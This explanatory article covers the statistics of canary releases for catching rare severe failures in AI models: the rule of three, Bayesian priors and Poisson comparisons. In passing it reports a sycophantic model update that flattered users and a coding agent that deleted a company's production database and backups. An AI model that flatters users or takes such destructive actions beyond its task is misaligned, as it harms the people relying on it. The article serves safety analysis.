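# Statistical power of canary releases to detect rare severe model failures

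## What a canary release is and what it is meant to catch

A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to a new version of software, or a new AI model, while the rest stays on the old one. Engineers compare the two for a limited time and then decide whether to give the new version to more users. The name comes from coal mining, where caged canaries would succumb to toxic gas before the miners did. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, trace the idea of using the birds this way to the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane, who proposed it in 1913. *Canary Release* (2014) gives "phased rollout" and "incremental rollout" as other names for the software technique.

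Canary releases are good at catching a new version that crashes or fails a large share of its requests. It is much less clear that they catch a failure that does serious harm but happens only once in a million responses.

### How a canary release works

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running large online services, defines canarying as the "partial and time-limited deployment of a change in a service" and its evaluation. The canary is the part of the service that runs the new version. It is compared with the baseline, the part that runs the old version, which Google's texts call the control. The canary share, f, is the fraction of all traffic that goes to the canary.

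Engineers install the new version on some of the servers and direct a share f of incoming requests to them. They can pick the users at random, start with the company's own employees, or start with one region. The monitoring system records the same metrics separately for the canary and the baseline, typically the share of requests that end in an error, the response time and the number of crashes. A person or a program compares the two. If they look alike, the operators widen the release. If something looks odd, they can pause it and investigate. If the canary is clearly worse, they roll back, which means sending all traffic to the old version again.

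At large companies, software does most of the comparing. In 2018, Google's Canary Analysis Service was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. As Davidovič and Beyer describe it, each evaluation consists of several checks, for example that the canary's crash rate is not significantly higher than the baseline's, and the release fails if any check fails. The service returns only a pass or fail. Kayenta automates the same kind of evaluation. Kaul and Phillips's *Introducing Kayenta* presents it as a joint open-source tool of Google and Netflix.

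The baseline has to run at the same time as the canary. If a company replaced the old version entirely on a Monday and compared that day's figures with the previous day's, it would be comparing a working day with a weekend, when people use many services differently.

Most companies use a progressive rollout, in which they raise the new version's share of traffic in stages, for example from 1% to 10% to 50% to 100%, and check the release at each stage. Google's engineers recommend a small first stage because nobody knows yet how the release behaves. At that stage they look only at the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests.

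### How a canary limits damage

The workbook illustrates the benefit with a web service whose new version returns errors for 20% of requests. If the company releases that version to everyone at once, 20% of all requests fail until someone repairs it. With a canary share of 5%, only 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%, of all requests fail. The damage during the canary is proportional to the canary share.

An overall error rate of 1% may be impossible to tell from the ordinary errors of a busy service, so monitoring only the overall rate can miss a badly broken canary. Engineers have to split the figures by version to see the canary's 20% error rate.

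Google expresses the benefit of a canary release in terms of an error budget, the share of requests that a service can fail while still meeting its objective. If the objective is to answer 99.9% of requests properly over 30 days, the budget is 0.1%. Suppose traffic is even and a new version fails every request it receives. It would use up the 30-day budget in about 43 minutes if it received all the traffic, but in 72 hours if it received 1%, which is ample time to notice the problem.

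Most of the evidence that canaries do this comes from companies that use or sell the tools. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. Davidovič and Beyer credit Google's canary service with probably preventing hundreds of serious outages, but they admit that they struggled to measure its effect and ended up reading reports on large outages to judge which ones it could have stopped. These figures are rough and mostly describe outages.

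Limiting the harm also depends on someone recognising the defect while the canary is still small. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update of its GPT-4o model on a small number of users, whose reactions looked favourable, and then released it to everyone over two days. The new model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the trial lacked the right signals to show this, and that the full rollback took about 24 hours. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the company also deploys changes to small canary groups first, yet in August 2025 a routing error that initially affected 0.8% of requests to one of its models went on degrading answers for weeks. After further regressions in its coding tool in 2026, Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might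 make the model less capable (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

Google's engineers say in a footnote that their error-budget model holds only for availability and "obviously does not cover the impact of incidents, such as a data leak."

An error budget counts every failed request equally. This is reasonable when a page fails to load, because the user can load it again. But if one request among millions exposes a customer's medical records, it may do more harm than all the year's timeouts combined, and rolling back the release will not make the records private again.

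### Common defects and rare severe failures

Operators therefore want a canary to limit the damage from common defects, as in the workbook's example, and also to reveal rare severe failures. A rare severe failure is an output or action that occurs in very few responses but does serious harm each time. Its failure rate, p, is the probability that one response contains it, and its severity is the harm that one occurrence does. The chance that the failure appears during the canary depends on p and the number of responses, but not on severity, so a catastrophic failure is no more likely to appear than a trivial one with the same p.

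If a language-model service sends 10 million responses a day and has a canary share of 1%, its canary sends 100,000 responses a day, or about 70 a minute. The largest services are far bigger. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

If the new version in this service fails 20% of requests, the canary produces about 14 errors in its first minute. If it instead has a failure that occurs once in a million responses, the canary produces one every ten days on average, and the service would produce ten a day after full release. A 99.9% objective allows 10,000 failed responses a day, so those ten would use only a thousandth of the error budget, regardless of how much they harmed the people who received them.

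Conversations with people in crisis are one source of such failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. If the example service had the same mix, its canary would receive about 50 messages a day with signs of suicidal thinking and about 10 with signs of psychosis or mania. Most of the answers would presumably be acceptable, but suppose, for illustration, that the new version gives dangerous advice in reply to one in a hundred of the messages with signs of suicidal thinking. The failure rate across all messages would then be 0.0005 × 0.01, or 5 in a million. On average, the canary would give such an answer once every two days, and the full service 50 times a day.

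OpenAI is wary of live measurements of these conversations because they are so uncommon that small differences in method can change the figures considerably. It also tests its models beforehand on deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that some risks emerge only over a long conversation or across several separate ones. Counting single responses is therefore a simplification, since a response that is harmless on its own can be dangerous given what the person wrote an hour earlier.

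The other example concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. OpenAI treats "data-destructive actions" as a distinct risk in the system card, or safety document, for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, together with its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that it took a single call to the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The incident shows how much harm one action can do, although nobody has linked it to a canary release and a single incident gives no failure rate.

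*The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) reports that in simulated tasks OpenAI measured destructive behaviour at 0.019% for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, against 0.003% for the earlier GPT-5.5, a sixfold increase. Simulated tasks may differ a good deal from live ones. If the rates did carry over to the example service, a day's canary would contain about 19 destructive actions, where the old model would have produced 3. Someone counting them could well notice the difference. A one-hour canary would contain 0.8 on average, against 0.1 for the old model, and could easily contain none.

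Giving such agents only a small share of traffic may also not limit the damage enough. It reduces the number of customers at risk, but not the harm to a customer whose database is deleted. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a canary stage that can restrict an agent's permissions as well as its traffic, and suggests that splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises.

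### Statistical power and false alarms

A comparison between canary and baseline can err by stopping a harmless release or by passing a harmful one. The false alarm rate is the probability that a test raises the alarm when the new version is no worse than the old. Statistical power is the probability that it raises the alarm when the new version is worse by a stated amount. If a test has a false alarm rate of 5% and 80% power to detect a doubling of the failure rate, it will stop about five of every hundred harmless releases. Of every hundred releases that double the failure rate, it will stop about 80 and pass the other 20.

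A canary's power depends on how much worse the new version is. The same canary can be almost certain to expose a version that fails 20% of requests but almost certain to miss one that fails once in a million, so a claim that a canary process "has high power" means little unless it specifies the failure rate to be detected.

Operators can raise the power by making the test more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. Google's workbook describes the trade-off without statistics: an overly strict definition of acceptable behaviour makes good releases look bad, and a loose one lets bad releases through. False alarms delay releases, and engineers who see many of them may start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Davidovič and Beyer report cases at Google in which users disregarded a failed canary and pushed a broken release. Collecting more responses improves the power without causing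 more false alarms, but it takes a larger canary share or a longer wait.

Canaries are usually short. *Canary Release* advises against using a canary as an A/B test, an experiment that compares two variants to test a hypothesis, partly because such a test can take days to reach statistical significance, while a canary should finish in minutes or hours. Google's service needs at least five minutes of data, which in the example would be about 350 responses. A company that releases every day and follows Google's advice to run only one canary at a time cannot let each one run for a week.

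For language models the customary periods are longer, but a derivation for them is hard to find. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) finds "little formal treatment" of canary releases for models whose incoming data change over time, and calls fixed comparison windows and rollback margins "operational folklore." *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt and watching response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, which is probably typical advice. In the example service, the new prompt would handle between 500,000 and 2 million responses in that time, so a failure with a rate of one in a million would occur 0.5 to 2 times on average.

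## How much traffic is needed to see a rare failure once

A failure that occurs once on average during a canary may not occur at all in a given run. If it does not, even a very sensitive comparison with the baseline cannot detect it. The probability that a canary catches a failure is therefore at most the probability that the failure occurs at least once during the canary.

### The chance of at least one failure

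Suppose that each response of the new version contains the failure with probability p, independently of all the others. A single response is then free of the failure with probability 1 − p. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, all n responses are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one failure then depends only on np, the average number of failures in n responses. It is 39% for an average of 0.5, 63% for an average of 1, and 86% for an average of 2. In the example service, the usual trial of a new prompt on 5–10% of traffic for a day or two would carry a 14% to 61% chance of not seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

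To find how many responses give a chosen chance C of at least one failure, set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and take logarithms:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

For C = 95%, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so n is about 3/p. A 50% chance takes 0.69/p responses, and a 99% chance takes 4.6/p. The figures below assume the example service's canary, which handles 100,000 responses a day, or about 4,170 an hour.

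| Failure rate p | Responses for a 95% chance of one failure | Time this takes | Chance in a one-hour canary | Chance in a one-day canary | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 34% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 4% | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 0.4% | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 0.04% | 1% | 1 |

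A one-day canary will almost certainly contain at least one failure if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the rate is 1 in a million, more than nine in ten one-day canaries will contain no failure, and only about 1 in 240 one-hour canaries will contain one.

More traffic helps less than one might expect. If the full service would produce d failures a day, a canary with share f produces f × d a day on average, and it needs an average of three for a 95% chance of at least one. The time in days is therefore

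T ≈ 3 / (f × d)

and the size of the service matters only through d. A service with ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day and a canary share of 1% would very probably meet a one-in-a-million failure within three hours. But at that size such a failure would happen 2,500 times a day after full release. A failure that happened ten times a day across the whole service would have a rate of 1 in 250 million, and the 1% canary would again need 30 days. Large companies can detect much lower failure rates than small ones, but for a given number of harmed users per day they have to wait just as long.

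The calculation assumes that someone or something recognises the failure when it occurs. It also treats all responses alike, although a request for a recipe is much less likely to draw a dangerous answer than a message from someone in crisis. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can behave safely in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They give each request i its own probability p_i, so that the chance of at least one failure becomes

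1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If the canary receives a random sample of all requests, the simpler formula still works, with p as the average failure probability across requests. A failure rate of one in a million can mean that every response carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one request in 10,000 carries a 1% risk and the others none. The canary needs about 3 million responses in both cases. It would need more if the risky requests were clustered, or came mostly from users outside the canary.

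### What a canary without failures shows

Engineers usually do not know the failure rate p. They know that the canary handled n responses and that nobody found the failure, and they want to know how high p could still be.

The usual method is to look for the rate at which such a clean result would have been quite unlikely, say 5%. Calling that rate p_U, one solves (1 − p_U)^n = 0.05 and gets

p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

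This is the exact 95% binomial upper confidence limit for zero failures. It comes from the same equation as before, so it is also about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 10 responses, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%. For 100 responses, they are 2.95% and 3%. For the 100,000 responses of a one-day canary, the difference is negligible.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons, many of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They recommend using the rule when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths has shown that the death rate is probably below 3%, which may be much higher than patients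 would assume from "no deaths so far".

Seeing no failures in n responses is compatible with every failure rate from zero to about 3/n, so it sets an upper limit on the rate but can't show that the rate is zero, however large n is. A one-day canary is always clean if the new version never fails, and it is clean about 90% of the time if the version fails once in a million responses. A clean day therefore barely distinguishes these two versions, although it practically rules out a version that fails once in 10,000 responses.

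For the example service, the limit after a day without a failure on 1% of traffic is 3 in 100,000, which is compatible with up to 300 failures a day after full release, at 10 million responses a day. After only an hour without a failure, the limit corresponds to 7,200 failures a day. In general, if a canary receives a fraction f of traffic for T days without a failure, the limit is 3/(f × T) failures a day after full release, whatever the size of the service.

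The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a canary of this length would show no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what was known about the new version beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

An ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that an interval starting at zero can only be wrong at the upper end, so a program that keeps 2.5% there is giving 97.5% confidence. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Either convention is defensible, but two teams that use different ones will get different limits from the same canary.

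The exact method also works when the failure did occur in the canary. After one failure, the upper limit is the rate at which there would have been a 5% chance of seeing zero or one failure, about 4.7/n. If the one-day canary contains a single failure, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000, or between 2.5 and 560 failures a day after full release. An interval this wide is of little use for estimating how often the failure will happen. But one failure does show that the new version can fail in this way, and if the failure is severe enough, that may be all the engineers need to stop the release.

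*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities, as a team might when it tracks several kinds of failure. Suppose the canary contained none of five kinds of severe failure. Applying the rule to each kind and adding the five limits gives 15/n, but applying it once to "any of the five" gives 3/n from the same data. Teams that want a limit on the total risk should therefore count the failures together before calculating it.

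### The same limit in aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers certifying aircraft faced this problem long before canary releases became common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA start from the same formula. They were concerned with software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than about one in a billion.

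"The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" writes the number of inputs, n, as K × t, where K is the number of inputs per unit of time and t is the duration. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 inputs in ten hours. To keep the chance of a failure in that time to one in a billion, it can fail on at most about 3 in every 10^15 inputs. The average time to a failure is then about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy of the system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. With ten copies, which the paper treats as about the most anyone could usually afford, it would take 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

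One possible solution was to use the history of repairs. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again. A "reliability growth model" then extrapolates from the increasing time between failures. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

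Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives only one input a day in service, but that engineers can test at ten inputs a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. This doesn't help with flight control, where inputs arrive continuously. It is more relevant to language models, because a company can run a model on recorded requests much faster than people sent them. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking surely takes longer for medical advice or a long series of an agent's actions.

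Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They show that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again. To expect a typical time to failure of a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing.

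Littlewood and Strigini defend such strict targets. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A test would almost certainly miss any one of these faults, but a program with many of them, running on many machines, can fail fairly often.

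Regulators and standards bodies largely accepted that testing alone could not show that software failures were extremely rare. The guidance for civil aircraft software that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, because the available methods could not give enough confidence in one. Guidelines for British nuclear power stations did not allow safety-critical software to be assigned a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed, so plant designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

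The best-known modern version of the argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when the report was published.

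Those 275 million miles would only show that the death rate is probably not above the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would show that the injury rate is probably not above the human one. According to the report, the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the failure-free distance needed by more than three quarters.

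Ten years later, Waymo has almost covered that distance. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 55 crashes. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it bases them on public crash reports and publishes the data.

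This is strong evidence on serious crashes, but it does not quite settle Kalra and Paddock's question. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and human drivers in its cities have such crashes at roughly twenty times the death rate in the RAND report. A difference in the combined rate can therefore appear much sooner than a difference in deaths. Waymo also gathered most of this evidence by running a taxi service, after deciding on other grounds that its cars were ready. RAND's warning about proving safety through test drives before release has held up well.

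Rare failures are easier to measure in language-model services than in aircraft or cars, because the services can collect millions of trials in a few weeks. Many of them can realistically aim to show a failure rate below one in a million. The rates that Butler and Finelli had in mind are much harder to demonstrate. Even with 2.5 billion failure-free responses a day, it would take more than a thousand years to demonstrate a rate of 3 in 10^15.

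### What prior evidence adds

The analysis so far has used only evidence from the canary. In practice, before a new version receives any live traffic, engineers also have the old version's record, the results of earlier tests and some idea of how much has changed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by expressing beliefs about p as a probability distribution, called the prior. Updating the prior with the canary data gives a new distribution, called the posterior.

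The usual prior for a failure rate p is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). A canary with n responses and no failures multiplies this density by (1 − p)^n, so the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). The parameter b acts roughly like a count of clean responses already seen, and the canary adds n more.

Suppose a team wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million. From the old version's record and its own tests, it chooses Beta(1, 2,000,000) as its prior. This has a mean of 1 in 2 million and gives an 86% probability that the rate is below one in a million. When a = 1, the probability that p is below some value q, after n clean responses, is

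1 − (1 − q)^(b + n)

This is the formula for one sighting with b + n in place of n, so the team needs b + n to be about 3 million. The prior contributes 2 million, which leaves 1 million for the canary and reduces the required time from 30 days to 10.

The team has saved 20 days only if its earlier evidence was worth 2 million clean live responses. Someone else might start from a prior that assumes as little as possible, but there are several of these. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to all failure rates from 0 to 100%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also standard and gives more weight to rates close to 0 and 100%.

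| Prior | Probability that p is below 1 in a million, before the canary | The same after one clean day | Clean days needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.0001% | 9.5% | 30 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.06% | 35% | 19 |
| The team's, Beta(1, 2,000,000) | 86% | 88% | 10 |

The uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior also represents very little knowledge, but it cuts the waiting time by more than a third. The two priors would give similar answers if the data contained many failures, but with none the choice makes a large difference. Letting both a and b shrink towards zero does not give a valid posterior when there are no failures. Littlewood and Strigini met the same problem in their calculation for failures per hour.

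*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that analysts should use the information they have, since supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice. It also argues against using the 95% upper limit as a cautious estimate in later decisions. In the team's case, the posterior after one clean day has an upper limit of 14 failures a day across the full service, but a mean of only about 5. If the old version is known to cause 10 a day, a manager who compares this with the upper limit will keep the old version, even though the new one is expected to harm about half as many people. That expectation is reliable only if the prior is sound.

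The posterior also gives the chance that the full release will go well. For a Beta prior with a = 1, the probability that the next m responses contain no failure is

(b + n) / (b + n + m)

With the uniform prior and a clean one-day canary, the next 100,000 responses have a 50% chance of also being clean. Littlewood and Strigini found the same rule for hours of operation. After full release, the example service produces 100,000 responses in about 14 minutes, and the chance of a first full day without any failure is only 1%, or 17% with the team's much more favourable prior. The 1% is probably too pessimistic, because hardly anyone releasing a new version thinks it is as likely to fail on 60% of requests as on a tiny fraction of them. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that their own version of this prior is "rather unrealistic".

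They then ask how strong a more realistic prior would have to be. In their example, a program has passed a 1,000-hour test and must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. One of the most modest priors that supports this conclusion gives the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test starts, so the test adds four percentage points. The canary in the table adds even less, raising the team's confidence from 86% to 88%. A short test without failures can make someone confident of a very low failure rate only if they were nearly confident already.

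The strength of the prior evidence matters more than the length of a typical canary. A company might cite the fact that its last 20 releases introduced no serious failure. Littlewood and Strigini treat such a record as a series of independent trials with an unknown chance of success. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next trial succeeds after k successes in a row is (k + 1)/(k + 2). For 20 releases this is 21/22, which leaves almost a 5% chance that the next release introduces a serious failure. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the releases are alike, and they know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

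Applying the old version's record to the new version assumes that the update changed nothing important, which is what the canary is supposed to check. If the old version has produced 100 million responses without the failure, this assumption would justify using Beta(1, 100,000,000) for the new version and skipping the canary. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a bad repair can introduce a fault far worse than the one it removed. The only way they see to become confident that a repair has not done so is to run the program for a long time.

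It is more sensible to allow for both possibilities, with, for example, a 95% chance that the new version is as free of the failure as the old one and a 5% chance that the update introduced a fault. One day without a failure reduces the 5% to almost nothing if the fault would cause a failure once in 10,000 responses, but only to 4.5% if it would cause one in a million. In the second case, reducing it to 0.3% takes 30 days without a failure.

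## Telling a rise in a rare failure from its normal rate

Many severe failures also occur in the old version. Suppose the old model in the example service gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 responses, and engineers want to know whether the new model does so more often. A one-day canary of 100,000 responses will contain one dangerous response on average even if the rate hasn't changed. The chance of seeing at least one is 63% if the rate is the same and 86% if it has doubled, so seeing one is only weak evidence of an increase. Engineers have to compare the number of failures in the canary with the number in the baseline.

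### Comparing two counts

The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If the events occur μ times on average, the probability of exactly x events is

e^(−μ) × μ^x / x!

Suppose the canary handles n_c responses with failure rate p_c, and the baseline handles n_b responses with failure rate p_b. The canary then averages μ_c = n_c × p_c failures, and the baseline averages μ_b = n_b × p_b. If engineers know the normal rate, they can check whether the canary's count is surprisingly high. Otherwise, they can only look at how the failures divide between the canary and the baseline.

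The total of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, with mean μ_c + μ_b. Take the probability of x failures in the canary and k − x in the baseline, and divide it by the probability of k failures in total. The exponentials cancel, leaving

[k! / (x! (k − x)!)] × q^x × (1 − q)^(k−x), with q = μ_c / (μ_c + μ_b)

Given k failures in total, the number in the canary follows a binomial distribution, where each failure independently has probability q of being in the canary. If the canary and baseline handle equally many responses, q = R / (1 + R), where R = p_c / p_b is the ratio of their failure rates. The probability q therefore depends only on this ratio, and the unknown normal rate isn't needed. It is 1/2 if the two versions fail equally often, 2/3 if the new one fails twice as often, and 10/11 if it fails ten times as often.

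The exact test computes the probability that at least x of the k failures would fall in the canary if the two failure rates were equal. It raises the alarm if this probability, the p-value, is at most 5%. With equal arms and ten failures, a split of eight in the canary to two in the baseline has a p-value of 5.5%, which is slightly too high to raise the alarm, while nine to one has 1.1%. With equal arms, the test needs at least five failures in total to raise the alarm, because when every failure falls in the canary, the p-value is 3.1% for five failures but 6.3% for four.

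Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, trace the method to Przyborowski and Wilenski, who used it in 1940 to compare weed seed counts in samples of clover seed. It is also common in medicine. Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, discuss a study that found 41 cases of breast cancer in 28,010 person-years among women examined with X-ray fluoroscopy, and 15 cases in 19,017 person-years among women who were not. If the rates were equal, each case would have a 59.6% chance of falling in the first group, and the chance of 41 or more of the 56 cases doing so would be about 2.4%. A one-sided test at the 5% level would therefore reject equal rates. This result rests on 56 cases and a rate 1.9 times as high in the first group.

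Traffic changes during the day, and the share of difficult requests may change too. Lindon and Malek (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, prove that these changes don't bias the comparison if they affect both versions in proportion. The probability that the next failure comes from the canary then depends only on the traffic shares and the ratio R. This is another reason to run the two versions at the same time.

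Clustered failures can cause false alarms. If one user retries a request and receives the same dangerous answer six times, the test treats this as six independent events. Counting affected users or conversations is safer.

The exact test is also cautious. Because counts are whole numbers, its true false alarm rate is usually below the stated 5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson propose the E-test, which estimates the normal rate from the pooled data and calculates how unusual the difference between the counts would be at that rate. For zero weed seeds in one sample and three in the other, the exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 25% and the E-test gives 8.8%. Halving these for a one-sided test gives 12.5% and 4.4%, so a canary with three failures against none would trigger an alarm at the 5% level under the E-test but not the exact test. In Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's calculations, the E-test's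 false alarm rate exceeded the stated level only occasionally and by a negligible amount. The E-test seems the better choice for very small counts, although the exact test is easier to explain.

### How many failures the comparison needs

The required number of failures follows from the binomial distribution. Let q_0 be the canary's expected share of failures if the rates are equal and q_1 its share if the new version is worse by the stated amount. Approximating the binomial by a normal distribution gives a total of

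k ≈ [(z_α √(q_0(1 − q_0)) + z_β √(q_1(1 − q_1))) / (q_1 − q_0)]²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided false alarm rate of 5%, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. For a doubling with equal arms, q_0 is 1/2, q_1 is 2/3, and k is about 54 failures. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the two arms together produce an average of three failures for every 100,000 responses per arm. The test therefore needs about 1.8 million responses per arm, which takes 18 days in the example service.

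This is slightly optimistic, because the exact test has only about 76% power with 54 expected failures. It reaches 80% at about 60 failures, which takes 2 million responses per arm and 20 days. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's tables give the same figure for a doubling, and show that the test's true false alarm rate at that size is 3.7%.

The comparison is easier if the old rate is already known. The other 99% of the service produces about 99 failures a day, so after a week or so its rate is known to within a few percent, and the canary's count can be compared with a nearly fixed number. The normal approximation gives a requirement of about 0.8 million canary responses. An exact Poisson calculation gives 0.9 million, which takes nine days to collect instead of 20. The alarm is set at 15 or more failures, where the old version would average nine.

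| Rise from 1 in 100,000 | Comparison | Canary responses, approximate | Canary responses, exact | Time by the exact figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | Baseline of equal size | 1.8 million | 2 million | 20 days |
| Doubling | Old rate known | 0.8 million | 0.9 million | 9 days |
| Tenfold | Baseline of equal size | 62,000 | 93,000 | 22 hours |
| Tenfold | Old rate known | 23,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours |

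A tenfold rise shows up within a day. If the old rate is known, two failures in 30,000 responses are enough for an alarm, because the old version would produce only 0.3 on average. The normal approximation is much less accurate here because there are so few failures. With 62,000 responses per arm, the exact test would have a power of about 56%, not the 80% the approximation gives. According to Pena (2012), sample sizes from the exact test guarantee the intended power but are larger than necessary, while those from the normal approximation are smaller and may not reach it.

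Companies often size their rollouts with a simpler formula. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe how Microsoft runs a controlled experiment at each stage of a release and estimates the number of users per group as

n = 16σ² / (Δ² × μ²)

where μ is the metric's mean, σ its standard deviation and Δ the relative change to detect. For a failure with rate p, the mean is p and σ² is almost exactly p, so n is 16 / (Δ² × p). A doubling from 1 in 100,000 would then need 1.6 million responses per arm, close to the figure above. A 10% rise would need 160 million, which would take the example canary more than four years.

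Xia and colleagues report that a week in the earliest test group was enough to detect a 10% change in a crash metric for Office. Such a group usually has at most a few hundred users. This sensitivity is realistic for a metric to which most users contribute, but not for one that is zero for nearly all of them.

### The choice of baseline

Kayenta's own guidance advises against using the whole remaining service as the baseline, although that is the better choice on the figures. *Best practices for configuring canary*, in the documentation for Spinnaker, the release tool that includes Kayenta, tells engineers to start a separate baseline alongside the canary. This baseline should run the old version, be the same size as the canary, start at the same time and receive the same type and amount of traffic. Kaul and Phillips say that engineers typically create three new instances each for the baseline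 and the canary.

A newly started server differs from one that has been running for weeks. Its cache, where it keeps recently used data, is still empty, and it uses a different amount of memory. A canary might therefore look slow next to the production servers even if it ran the same software. Google Cloud adds that production servers may distribute their load differently.

Google's workbook instead defines the control as the rest of the service. This has the same problem, since some machines are overloaded or run a different operating-system kernel, and Google warns that these differences can affect the comparison as much as the release does. Davidovič and Beyer's service lets the release tool choose any part of the remaining service as the control. Their service accounts for how recently a process restarted when it learns normal behaviour.

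Of Kayenta's conditions, only the requirement that the baseline be the same size as the canary reduces statistical power. Engineers could start a larger baseline at the same time as the canary and give each server the same load in both groups. By the approximate formula, detecting a doubling takes 18 days with a baseline of equal size, 13 days with one twice as large, 11 with one three times as large, nine with one nine times as large and eight with the whole service. A new baseline three times the canary's size, on 3% of traffic, provides two thirds of the possible reduction in time without comparing new servers with old ones.

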